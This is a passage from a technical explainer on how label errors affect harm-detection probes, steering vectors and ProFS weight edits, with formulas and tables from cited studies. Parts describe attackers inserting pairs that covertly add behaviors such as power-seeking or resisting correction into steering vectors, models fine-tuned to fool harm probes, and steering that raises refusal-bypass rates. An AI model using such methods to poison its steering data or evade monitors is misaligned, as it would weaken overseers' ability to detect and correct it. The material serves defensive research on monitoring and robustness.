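Logistic regression has no such guarantee. Annotators mark even an obviously harmful text as safe with probability α, so the share of "harmful" labels levels off at 1 − α, while a logistic curve keeps rising toward 1. Because of this mismatch, the fitted probe can point in a slightly different direction than it would with correct labels. The direction stays the same if the activations of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, but real activations only roughly fit that description. Like swapped pairs in DPO, mislabeled texts far from the boundary affect the fit most, because the probe assigns their wrong labels a very low probability.

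A probe can also memorize labels when it has more weights than examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on at most 1,024 texts, using Gemma-2-9B activations of 3,584 numbers each. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression could fit almost any labeling of so few texts.

Small samples cause trouble even for the difference of means. Texts vary in thousands of ways unrelated to harm, and in a small sample this variation does not average out. Wrong labels shorten the signal but leave the variation as large as before. Suppose each of d activation values varies with standard deviation σ, and the class averages are a distance D apart. With n texts in each group, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is about

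(1 − a − b)D / √((1 − a − b)²D² + 2dσ²/n).

A cosine of 1 means the directions match. The table shows the resulting true AUROC for an imaginary model with d = 4,000, σ = 1 and D = 4.

| Texts in each group | Correct labels | Wrong labels at the BeaverTails rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 750 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Making up for the errors takes about 1.85 times as many texts (1/0.736²). A developer with thousands of labeled texts usually has enough.

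### Errors that a probe can learn

More data does not help when annotators react to something other than harm. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 texts, and half of the texts in each class contain profanity, so profanity says nothing about harm. Annotators are swayed by it anyway:

| Texts | Number | Marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and profane | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful and polite | 500 | 300 |
| Harmless and profane | 500 | 200 |
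| Harmless and polite | 500 | 0 |

Of the 1,000 texts marked harmful, 80% are harmful and 70% are profane. Of the 1,000 marked safe, 20% are harmful and 30% are profane. Let h be the change in activations that comes with harm, and s the change that comes with profanity. If the two changes simply add up, the difference of means is

(0.8 − 0.2)h + (0.7 − 0.3)s = 0.6h + 0.4s.

Random errors at the same rate would give 0.6h. The extra term turns the probe toward profanity, by 34 degrees if h and s are perpendicular and equally long. If annotators misjudged 60% of the polite threats and harmless swearing instead of 40%, the probe would be 0.4h + 0.6s and would on average score harmless swearing above polite threats.

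In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) show the same contrast in a real language model. They recorded the activations of a model from the GPT-4 family on science questions. They trained one probe on only some of the numbers in each activation, then used its predictions on 13,000 other examples as labels to train a second probe on all the numbers. The second probe could therefore reproduce every mistake the first one made.

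The second probe mostly learned the first probe's mistakes. It was barely more accurate than its labels, which were the first probe's predictions, and it agreed with them more often than they were correct. When the researchers instead used labels with random errors at the same rate, the second probe became much more accurate than its labels. They also randomly flipped some of the first probe's predictions. A second probe trained on these labels was about as accurate as the first probe, so it had averaged out the random flips and kept the first probe's learnable mistakes.

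### Labels from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues ran this test as part of a larger study of whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. They used the weak model as a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In most of the study, they fine-tuned the strong model on the weak model's predictions, and it consistently became more accurate than the weak model. They saw a similar pattern when they kept both models fixed and trained only linear probes.

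The effect also appeared with images. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 56.6% accuracy. Burns and colleagues trained probes on these labels, using activations from two stronger vision models that had been trained without class labels. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. They closed about half the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that of the correctly trained probes.

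These results are encouraging for harm labels only if annotators' mistakes are hard to predict from the activations. A larger model may have trouble imitating a small model's mistakes but imitate people's mistakes easily, since language models learn from human writing. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve.

### Probes compared with fine-tuning

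Fine-tuning can fit a task better than training a probe, but it can also fit wrong labels better. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10N, a ten-class image dataset with several sets of human labels. They either trained a probe on a pre-trained network or trained the probe and then fine-tuned the whole network. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

| Network and method | Correct labels | Majority-vote labels | One annotator's labels | Worst labels (40% wrong) |
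|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, probe | 90.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50, probe then fine-tuning | 95.9% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 71.9% |
| DINOv2 (small), probe | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 (small), probe then fine-tuning | 98.2% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 67.4% |

With correct labels, fine-tuning beat the linear probe in both networks. With the worst labels, it trailed the probe by 13 points in ResNet-50 and by almost 24 in DINOv2. The probe also overtook fine-tuning at a lower noise level in DINOv2, the stronger network, where it was already ahead on majority-vote labels. On a 100-class version of the task, however, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on noisy labels still did slightly better than the probe (63.9% to 62.9%), which had been 10 points behind with correct labels.

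Even the probes lost accuracy when the label errors followed a pattern. On features from a larger version of DINOv2, randomly flipping 40% of the labels lowered a probe's accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.1%. The worst human labels, with about the same error rate, lowered it to 95.7%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also generated artificial errors that depended on the image. With 50% of the labels wrong in this way, accuracy was only 74.7%. Loss functions designed for noisy labels hardly helped, and the best of the four tested reached 96.7% on the worst human labels. A harm probe can tolerate fewer wrong labels than these image classifiers because it has only two classes.

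Burns and colleagues made part of the same comparison for language models. With correct labels, fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 82% on a set of language tasks, and probes on the final activations reached 72%. Both did worse with a weak model's labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels and then training a probe on correct ones gave 78%, the best result that used weak labels. A developer with many doubtful harm labels and a few careful ones could try the same approach, although the probe that reached 78% was trained on a full set of correct labels.

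Kantamneni and colleagues tested label noise in probes more directly, by randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the training labels in 113 yes-or-no tasks, including toxicity and hate speech. They compared logistic regression on ordinary activations with probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, hoping that using a few interpretable features would make a probe less sensitive to wrong labels. The sparse-autoencoder probes had no overall advantage at any flip rate. The researchers fixed the probe types in advance because they did not trust flipped validation labels as a basis for choosing between them. Both random flips and patterned errors make such a choice less reliable, but only patterned errors bias it.

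One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, also contained natural errors. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with only 13%, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes. Probes trained on the original labels matched the majority judgment about as often as those labels did.

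Logistic regression was the least accurate probe on the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, and a probe that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature was the most accurate. A probe with one feature has little capacity to learn annotators' habits. But since the probes' overall accuracy was about the same, the single-feature probe must have been less accurate on the other sentences. It would be a poor replacement for the full probe, though a developer could use it to find labels worth checking.

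### Wrong labels in the test set

A good probe looks worse than it is when the test labels are wrong. Suppose its true AUROC is A. Testing compares a random text marked harmful with a random text marked safe, and there are four possibilities:

| Text marked harmful | Text marked safe | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
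| Harmful | Harmful | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = 1/2 + (1 − a − b)(A − 1/2).

The same factor shortens the difference of means. With the BeaverTails figures, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.83, and a perfect probe scores 0.87. Differences between probes shrink too, so a true gain of 0.04 appears as 0.03.

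Wrong test labels distort a measure far more when it allows very few false alarms. Monitoring systems check huge numbers of harmless texts, so developers often measure the share of harmful texts a probe catches when it flags only 1% of the safe ones. If 11.6% of the "safe" test texts are really harmful, a perfect probe flags them all, and each counts as a false alarm. To keep the measured false alarm rate at 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold until the probe flags only about 9% of harmful texts. The perfect probe's measured catch rate is then about 7%.

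The AUROC formula assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class. When a probe has learned the annotators' habits, wrong test labels can make it look better than a more accurate probe. The next table uses the corpus with profanity again. It assumes that h and s are perpendicular and equally long, and that individual texts scatter around their group's average by 0.4 of that length.

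| Probe | AUROC on the annotators' labels | AUROC on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Measures harm only (h) | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Trained on the annotators' labels (0.6h + 0.4s) | 0.83 | 0.88 |

A developer who relied on the annotators' labels would choose the worse probe. A larger test set with the same kind of errors would make that choice look more certain. The developer needs a test set labeled by people who read more carefully, with enough polite threats and harmless swearing to show the difference between the two probes.

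### One label copied to every token

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained probes on 750 BeaverTails responses labeled harmful and 750 labeled benign, giving every token the label of its whole response. They then fine-tuned language models to produce activations that the probes scored as harmless.

At the estimated error rates, about 111 of the responses labeled harmful would be harmless, and about 87 of those labeled benign would be harmful. Copying each response's label to its tokens adds another kind of error, because many words in a harmful response, such as a burglary guide, would fit just as well in a harmless one, such as a recipe. If only a share q of the tokens in harmful responses have activations that differ from those in harmless ones, the difference of means over tokens is q(1 − a − b) times its full length, or 22%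 of it if q is 0.3.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because a token's activation also depends on the tokens before it. Once the instructions for opening a lock have begun, even the word "the" may carry a signal of harm. The copied label is least accurate for the opening words, before any harm has appeared. These errors can also change the direction the probe learns. For example, if harmful responses are numbered lists more often than harmless ones are, the probe may learn to detect lists.

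Many tokens do not make up for few responses. If a response has 100 tokens, one wrong label produces 100 wrong token labels that all push the probe in similar directions. The labels are about as informative as 1,500 separate judgments, however many tokens there are. Long responses and their label errors also affect the probe more than short ones do, because they contribute more tokens.

The best probe for each base model had an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89 on held-out responses. That is slightly above 0.87, the highest value the noise formula allows at the estimated error rates. With 250 test examples per class, the margin of error is about 0.03, so the excess could be due to chance. But even a measured value of 0.85 would imply a true AUROC of 0.98, which seems too good for a linear probe on such varied harms.

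One explanation is that BeaverTails has fewer wrong labels than the transition matrix suggests. The cleaning procedure changed only about 7% of the labels. If both labeled groups had a 7% error rate, a measured score of 0.88 would correspond to a score of 0.94 on correct labels, which is plausible. Another explanation is that the probes learned the annotators' habits, which raised their scores because the test labels contain the same errors. Testing the probes on a few hundred carefully relabeled responses would distinguish between these explanations.

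After fine-tuning, newly trained probes still had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents as evidence that harmfulness remains detectable. Whether this conclusion holds depends on the type of label error. Class-dependent errors would lower the values before and after fine-tuning by the same factor, so the comparison would still be fair. If the probes partly detect what annotators react to, the similar values show only that a mixture of harmfulness and those other features remains detectable. The researchers measured harmful behavior with a separate judge, so that measurement doesn't depend on these labels. Models trained against continually updated probes gave much less harmful help, so the noisy labels still provided a useful training signal.

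Developers can avoid copying a prompt's single label to every token by combining the token scores into one number, for example by averaging them, and comparing that number with the label. The probe then does not have to score neutral words in a harmful prompt as harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

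Averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues also designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens. If training also uses the maximum, a false-safe label mainly lowers the score of the token that looked most harmful.

Combining scores does not correct a wrong label on the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on validation data and gave the most weight to false alarms on prompts they treated as benign, some of which came from user traffic. If a probe flagged a real attack among those prompts, it would count as a false alarm and push the threshold up. In a combined system, they sent prompts with uncertain scores to a language model to be classified again. This can correct errors near the threshold, but not errors the probe makes with high confidence because annotators consistently mislabel that kind of prompt.

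### Probes trained on a few positive examples

Some harmful behavior is so rare that a developer may have only a handful of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples, with 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. Using all the negatives, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average.

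Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test wrong labels, which could shrink the difference of means. If one of k positive examples is really negative, the expected difference is only 1 − 1/k times as long as it would be with correct labels. The table uses the BeaverTails figure of 14.8% for the chance that a positive label is wrong.

| Positive examples | Chance that at least one is wrong | Signal left if exactly one is wrong |
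|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | None |
| 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

If the only positive example is mislabeled, the probe learns whatever distinguishes that text from the average negative, such as its topic or length. If one of three is mislabeled, two-thirds of the signal remains, but the peculiarities of the individual texts add as much noise as they would with correct labels. The average result over many sets of examples can therefore look acceptable even when some probes are useless. A developer with only three examples has none left to test whether their probe works.

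Errors among the negatives matter much less than errors among the positives. One positive mislabeled as negative among 1,750 negatives shortens the difference of means by less than 0.06%. Even if 1% of the negatives were really positive, about 17 examples and far more than the labeled positives, the difference of means would keep 99% of its length. Errors among the negatives should have a similarly small effect on Tyagi and Heimersheim's logistic probes, because these weight the classes equally. With three positives, each one counts as much as 583 negatives, which also makes a wrong positive label very damaging.

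Generating more positive examples does not correct wrong labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing it tenfold or more made the probes worse. If one of the originals has the wrong label, the model will probably write more texts like it, which would make the label seem better supported.

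Checking the positives by hand is the easiest way to protect a probe from wrong labels. Several experts can read three examples in minutes, and each wrong label they remove improves the probe more than hundreds of additional negatives would.

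## Steering vectors computed from mislabeled pairs

Swapped pairs mainly shorten a steering vector. Length matters more for steering than for probing, because a shorter vector changes the model's activations less.

### From contrastive pairs to a steering vector

The most common method for computing steering vectors is *contrastive activation addition*, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It was still in use in late 2026, for example in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

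Each pair is a multiple-choice question with two different answers attached. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the options are "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". For a vector that makes the model more willing to accept changes, the positive version ends with "A" and the negative version with "B". If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations at the answer letter for the two versions of pair i, the difference of means is

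v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

When the model later answers a user, the researcher adds αv to the activation of every token after the prompt. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the behavior.

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat with a vector for refusal. The average probability of the refusing answer was 56% with a multiplier of −1, 78% without steering and 86% with a multiplier of 1. Larger multipliers made the model's writing worse, which limits how strongly a developer can steer it.

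Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this average is the best single vector for moving negative activations onto their positive partners, as measured by squared distance. The proof applies to the pairs as recorded, so if some are swapped, the average is the best fit to a mix of correct and reversed shifts.

### Why swaps shorten the vector

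Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference. If a random share ε of the pairs is swapped, the expected vector is

(1 − ε)v + ε(−v) = (1 − 2ε)v.

This agrees with the formula for probes, since each swap puts one wrong text in each group. When 20% of the pairs are swapped, the vector keeps 60% of its expected length. A developer who keeps the old multiplier steers too weakly, but multiplying the old multiplier by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, restores the strength.

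As with a probe trained on a limited sample, swaps also turn the vector slightly. The expected angle between the computed vector and the true one is roughly given by

tan(angle) = s / ((1 − 2ε)√N),

where s is the typical sideways deviation of one pair's difference, relative to the length of v. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, provides data from which s can be estimated. He computed vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and compared those from small samples with those from 500 pairs. For most behaviors, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95. This implies that s is at most about 5, which gives the following figures for 800 pairs:

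| Pairs swapped | Length left | Angle from the true direction | Multiplier needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10° | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 12° | 1.25 |
| 20% | 60% | 16° | 1.67 |
| 30% | 40% | 23° | 2.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 41° | 5 |

A larger multiplier increases the sideways error as well as the intended shift. With 20% of pairs swapped, the sideways part of the retuned vector is about 29% as long as the intended shift, which is probably tolerable. With 40% swapped, it is 87% as long, so retuning can no longer recover clean steering.

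Developers can retune the multiplier without knowing what share of the pairs are swapped. Im and Li chose each multiplier by testing values from 0.5 to 3 on validation questions. If the best multiplier for clean data is 1, that range includes the value needed to correct for 30% swapped pairs, but not for 40%. Random swaps in the validation labels don't change which multiplier is best on average.

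Some methods learn steering strength from data, and poor data can reduce it too. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts how strongly to steer. One toxicity experiment in the paper added random noise to the training activations to simulate uninformative labels. The predictions moved toward 0.5, so the model received about half the usual steering everywhere.

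### How much corruption steering tolerates

Anderson and colleagues directly tested the effect of mislabeled pairs on steering vectors in March 2026. They used three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and six behaviors: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, protecting one's own survival and resisting correction. They computed each vector from 800 pairs and used 200 more for testing.

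For each model and behavior, the researchers tried multipliers between −2 and 2 and chose the largest one before performance stopped rising. They then corrupted the pairs in three ways: swapping the labels, inserting random data, or inserting pairs that demonstrated a different behavior. They did not retune the multiplier after corrupting the pairs, so their results include the full drop in performance caused by a shortened vector.

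Steering remained mostly effective until 10% to 20% of the data was corrupt. Higher rates of swapping weakened it noticeably, although the vector's angle changed little. Anderson and colleagues conclude that adjusting the steering strength would reverse most of this weakening, as the calculation above suggests.

Replacing pairs with random data had little effect for most models and behaviors. If the random data have no average difference between their positive and negative sides, replacing 30% of the pairs shortens the vector by 30%. Swapping the two sides of 30% of the pairs shortens it by 60%, because each swapped pair also cancels a correct one.

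In a separate test, the researchers changed the vector's angle directly. Steering still worked after moderate changes, though results varied widely, and in some cases the average score improved. Swapping the labels in 20% of pairs is expected to turn the vector by about 16 degrees, so this turn may matter less than the vector's loss of length.

### Pairs that bring in another behavior

Inserted pairs from another behavior pull the vector in a consistent direction, so retuning cannot remove their effect. If they replace a share η of the data and their own steering vector is w, the result is

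(1 − η)v + ηw.

The effect depends on how similar v and w are. Anderson and colleagues report a cosine of −0.12 between preferring immediate rewards and seeking power, so the two are nearly unrelated. Coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction are opposed, with a cosine of −0.67. The table shows the push along each behavior's direction when 30% of the pairs are replaced, assuming v and w both have length 1.

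| Inserted behavior | Push toward intended behavior | Push toward inserted behavior, clean data | Push toward inserted behavior, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unrelated (−0.12) | 0.66 | −0.12 | +0.22 |
| Opposed (−0.67) | 0.50 | −0.67 | −0.17 |

The vector still promotes the intended behavior in both cases. With the unrelated pair, it also begins to promote the inserted behavior, while with the opposed pair, it loses most of its ability to suppress the inserted behavior.

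The experiments showed that an attacker can introduce unwanted behavior this way, although in a few tests with Mistral and OLMo the inserted behavior did not increase. When it does increase, a developer may not notice, because the intended behavior still responded to steering and scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed. Finding the problem requires a test for the inserted behavior, which the developer may have no reason to suspect.

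*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that, depending on the behavior, steering raised the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's refusals by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, because the vectors overlapped with the directions involved in refusal.

### Replacing the average with a robust one

An ordinary average gives every activation equal weight, including the wrong ones. A *robust mean* tries to limit the influence of points that do not belong. Anderson and colleagues had most success with an estimator that Lee and Valiant (2022) published in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, give practical default settings for it. For the 800 positive activations, it works as follows:

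1. Take half of the activations, split them into ten chunks and average each chunk. The median of the ten averages, computed separately for each coordinate, is the provisional center.
2. Measure how far every activation lies from this center and discard the farthest ones. The share to discard should be at least the expected share of corrupt data.
3. For the remaining activations in the other half, add up their offsets from the center. Divide the sum by 800 and add the result to the center.

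The researcher repeats this for the negative activations and subtracts one estimate from the other.

With 20% swaps, each chunk of 40 contains about eight wrong activations, so the provisional center moves almost as far as an ordinary average would, and any recovery has to come from the later steps. Even if step 2 discards every wrong activation, only about 320 correct ones remain in the second half. The method divides their offsets by 800, which moves the estimate only 40% of the way back to its clean value. The final vector then has 76% of its clean length, compared with 60% for the ordinary average. A simplified version averages the remaining activations directly, which would restore the full length in this ideal case. Anderson and Phillips found it slightly more accurate in their tests.

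Swapped activations are also hard to identify in step 2. If D is the distance between the true group averages, a swapped activation's squared distance from the center is on average only (1 − 2ε)D² larger than a correct one's. At a 40% swap rate, this gap shrinks to a fifth of D², but the ordinary variation between texts does not shrink. The method then discards many correct activations and keeps many wrong ones.

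In the steering experiments, the estimator fully reversed the harm from random data at corruption levels up to 30%. It also reduced the harm from swapped labels at levels up to 30%, and from inserted pairs that showed an opposed behavior. It was unreliable at 40% corruption and when the inserted pairs showed a closely related behavior. For example, when power-seeking pairs contaminated the wealth-seeking data, it discarded genuine wealth-seeking activations as outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking.

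These results are purely empirical. Lee and Valiant's theorem assumes independent samples from a single distribution, which may produce extreme values but no corrupt data. Even at its loosest settings, the theorem requires tens of billions of samples.

### Why other robust methods found no outliers

Anderson and colleagues also tried the median of chunk averages alone, pruning each coordinate separately, and *quantum entropy scoring*, which looks for groups of points that stretch the data in unusual directions. Most of these methods gave nearly the same result as the ordinary average.

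Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers in steering data. This failure is surprising because the method had done best in the earlier study by Anderson and Phillips, where their version reduced the average's error from 2.47 to 1.04 on artificial data with 500 points in 500 dimensions.

The method starts removing points only if the variance in some direction exceeds a limit calculated for data that follow a bell curve. The limit must be high when there are more dimensions than points, because chance alone can then produce high variance in some directions. For 800 activations with 3,072 numbers each, as in Llama 3.2 3B, the limit is about 11 times the average variance. In the imaginary model used earlier for probes, swapping 20% of the labels raises the variance along the harm direction to only 3.6 times the average. Anderson and colleagues also suspect that real activations differ too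 much from a bell curve for the test to work well.

Increasing the training set to 8,068 pairs made the results vary less between runs, but corruption remained harmful and the Lee-Valiant estimator still removed only part of the effect. The researchers also tried taking a robust average of the paired differences instead of treating the two groups separately. This usually worked less well, even though a swapped pair's difference points the opposite way, which should make swaps easier to detect.

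### A direction that ignores swaps

Another way to find a direction is to take the *first principal component* of the paired differences. This is the direction along which the differences have the largest average squared length. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i. The calculation uses only the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, and

(−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Swapping the labels within any number of pairs therefore leaves the component unchanged. But the method doesn't determine which way along the component strengthens the behavior or how long the steering vector should be, so a developer has to set both.

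A few reliable labels are enough to set the steering vector's sign. If every correctly labeled pair points toward the behavior and 20% of labels are wrong, a majority vote over 11 pairs gives the wrong sign about 1% of the time. A few hand-checked pairs are safer if more than half the labels might be wrong.

This property does not hold in standard software, which subtracts the average difference before finding the component. When the labels are correct, this subtraction removes the shift that all the pairs share. One common method avoids this by reversing the sign of every second difference, so that the average is close to zero. Random labeling errors then have almost no effect.

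On correctly labeled data, the ordinary average usually steers better than the principal component. Im and Li compared the two on seven behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The average vector raised the mean probability of the refusing answer to 87.5%, compared with 64.5% for the principal component, and it also did better on the other six behaviors. They describe the component as the direction in which the differences vary most, so subtracting the average before computing it may explain part of the gap. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods produced similar vectors.

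Even without that subtraction, the principal component captures the behavior only if the behavior is the largest source of variation among the differences. If the two texts in each pair also differ in topic, the component may capture topic instead. Using the principal component also doesn't protect against errors that follow a pattern. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), vectors for a reasoning task mostly captured a preference for one output label, whether they were computed from averages or principal components.

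When fewer than about 30% of pairs are randomly swapped, retuning the average vector is the simpler remedy. The principal component is more useful when the share of swapped pairs is close to half, because the average vector is then nearly zero, but this requires that the two examples in each pair differ in little except the behavior.

### From multiple-choice questions to harm data

Multiple-choice pairs are unusually good data for steering vectors because the two versions of a question differ by a single letter, so topic, length and style cancel in the subtraction. Examples in harm datasets often have no such close match. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) built vectors from safety data by randomly pairing examples with opposite labels, using 128 pairs per vector. With random pairing, differences in topic cancel only if each topic is equally common under both labels.

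*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that the steering score of one method based on averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306 when about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. The method's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. This imbalance can occur even when every concept label is correct, but labeling errors can also cause it. For example, if annotators miss most harmful texts about medicine, the group marked harmful will contain too few medical texts, and the vector will partly encode the absence of that topic.

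Systematic errors can also distort a vector computed from multiple-choice data. Suppose the correct answer is "A" in half the pairs, and a labeler who favors "A" swaps the labels in 40% of the others. Only 20% of all pairs are mislabeled, but the vector becomes 0.6v + 0.4l, where l is the difference between the activations for "A" and "B". Anderson and colleagues swapped labels at random, so their results do not cover this case.

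Harm may also be harder to represent with one vector than the behaviors they tested. Braun found that steering works best when the differences for individual pairs point in similar directions, and a burglary guide and a racial insult probably change a model's activations in different ways. If the variance between pairs were ten times the figure used for the table above, a vector from 800 correct pairs would be off by about 29 degrees, and swapping the labels in 20% of the pairs would increase the error to 42 degrees.

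The test format also matters, because steering changes a model's choice between two letters much more easily than it changes a whole response. In Im and Li's experiments, steering with the average refusal vector could move the probability of the refusing answer from 23% to 88%, depending on the direction. When the model wrote free answers, reversing the direction changed GPT-4's rating of them by only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Anderson and colleagues also had a language model rate free answers to 100 questions in some of their tests on Llama 3.2 3B. Those ratings broadly followed the multiple-choice scores but were noisier.

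Random swaps shorten the steering vector as a matter of arithmetic, so they should do the same with harm pairs. The finding that steering tolerates 10% to 20% corruption is less likely to hold for harm pairs, because it depends on the behaviors tested, the fixed multipliers and the clean format of the pairs. A developer who builds a harm vector should try several multipliers on both harmful and harmless open-ended requests, and have people check the labels used to judge the answers.

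## Removing a harm direction from weights or activations

Instead of steering a model along a direction, a developer can remove the direction, so that the activations no longer vary along it. If u is a direction of length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

x − (u·x)u,

where u·x measures how far x lies along u. Replacing u with −u gives the same result, because the two minus signs cancel. The length of the original vector doesn't matter either, since the developer rescales it to 1. Removal therefore needs only the line along which harm varies. Steering also needs to know which end of that line is harmful and how far to push.

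If annotators swap the labels in 60% of the pairs used to compute a difference of means, the expected vector is −0.2v, where v is the expected vector with correct labels. Steering with it would push the model the wrong way, but given enough pairs, removing it removes the same component as removing v.

### How ProFS edits the weights

The difference of means still fails when half the pairs are swapped, because it averages to zero. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced a method without this weakness. ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) starts from pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text and does the following at each chosen layer:

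1. Run both texts of every pair through the model and record one activation vector for each text.
2. Subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix.
3. Average the vectors of the non-toxic texts to get the corpus mean, μ, and remove the direction of μ from every row. The result is the matrix T.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to T. This finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Keep the first k directions, v₁ to vₖ.
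5. Multiply the output weights of the layer's feed-forward block by I − P, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ. The block can then no longer write anything along those directions.

The edit needs no training, and the model runs at its usual speed afterwards. Uppaal and colleagues interpreted each direction by listing the words it makes most likely. In one layer of GPT-2, μ corresponded to commas and words like "the", the first two directions to swear words, and the next two to general topics such as politics. They removed two directions from GPT-2 and ten from larger models.

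### Why swapped pairs leave the edit unchanged

The directions in step 4 depend only on TᵀT, which is the sum of tᵀt over all rows t. Swapping a pair turns its row t into −t and leaves tᵀt unchanged, so ProFS ignores swaps for the same reason as the first principal component does in steering. Here is an example with two pairs and two activation values:

| | Correct labels | Second pair swapped |
|---|---|---|
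| Rows of T | (3, 1) and (2, −1) | (3, 1) and (−2, 1) |
| TᵀT, row by row | (13, 1), (1, 2) | (13, 1), (1, 2) |
| First direction, angle from the first axis | 5° | 5° |
| Average of the rows | (2.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Angle of the average | 0° | 63° |

The average turns by 63 degrees, while the first direction does not change. The first direction also stays the same in three cases where the preference losses fail: swap rates above one half, consistent mistakes on a single topic, and swaps chosen by an attacker.

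As in steering, software that first subtracts the average difference removes the immunity to swapped labels. In the example, the first direction would then be at 63 degrees with correct labels and 0 degrees after the swap.

### Tests on GPT-2 and newer models

Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They edited or trained the model on 500 pairs of texts, each containing a non-toxic text based on a Wikipedia article and a toxic version that a language model had generated. They then gave it prompts known to provoke toxic continuations and scored the output with an automatic classifier. The unedited model's toxicity was 48.0%.

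| Pairs swapped | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

DPO lost all its benefit at 40% swaps and made the model slightly worse than the original at 50%, where there are as many swapped pairs as correct ones. Training DPO on four times as many correctly labeled pairs lowered toxicity only to 36.4%. ProFS barely changed, and its 1.3-point rise in toxicity at 50% swaps is within the variation between runs. Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the positive and negative prompts of an earlier method that steers activations away from toxicity. This reversed the steering direction and, as expected, raised toxicity from 27.9% to 54.9%.

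*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran ProFS on newer models. *Perplexity* in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, DPO (2,000 pairs) | Toxicity, ProFS (500 pairs) | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 9.7 | 10.8 |
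| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 27.5% | 29.6% | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 29.1% | 23.1% | 15.8 | 18.8 |

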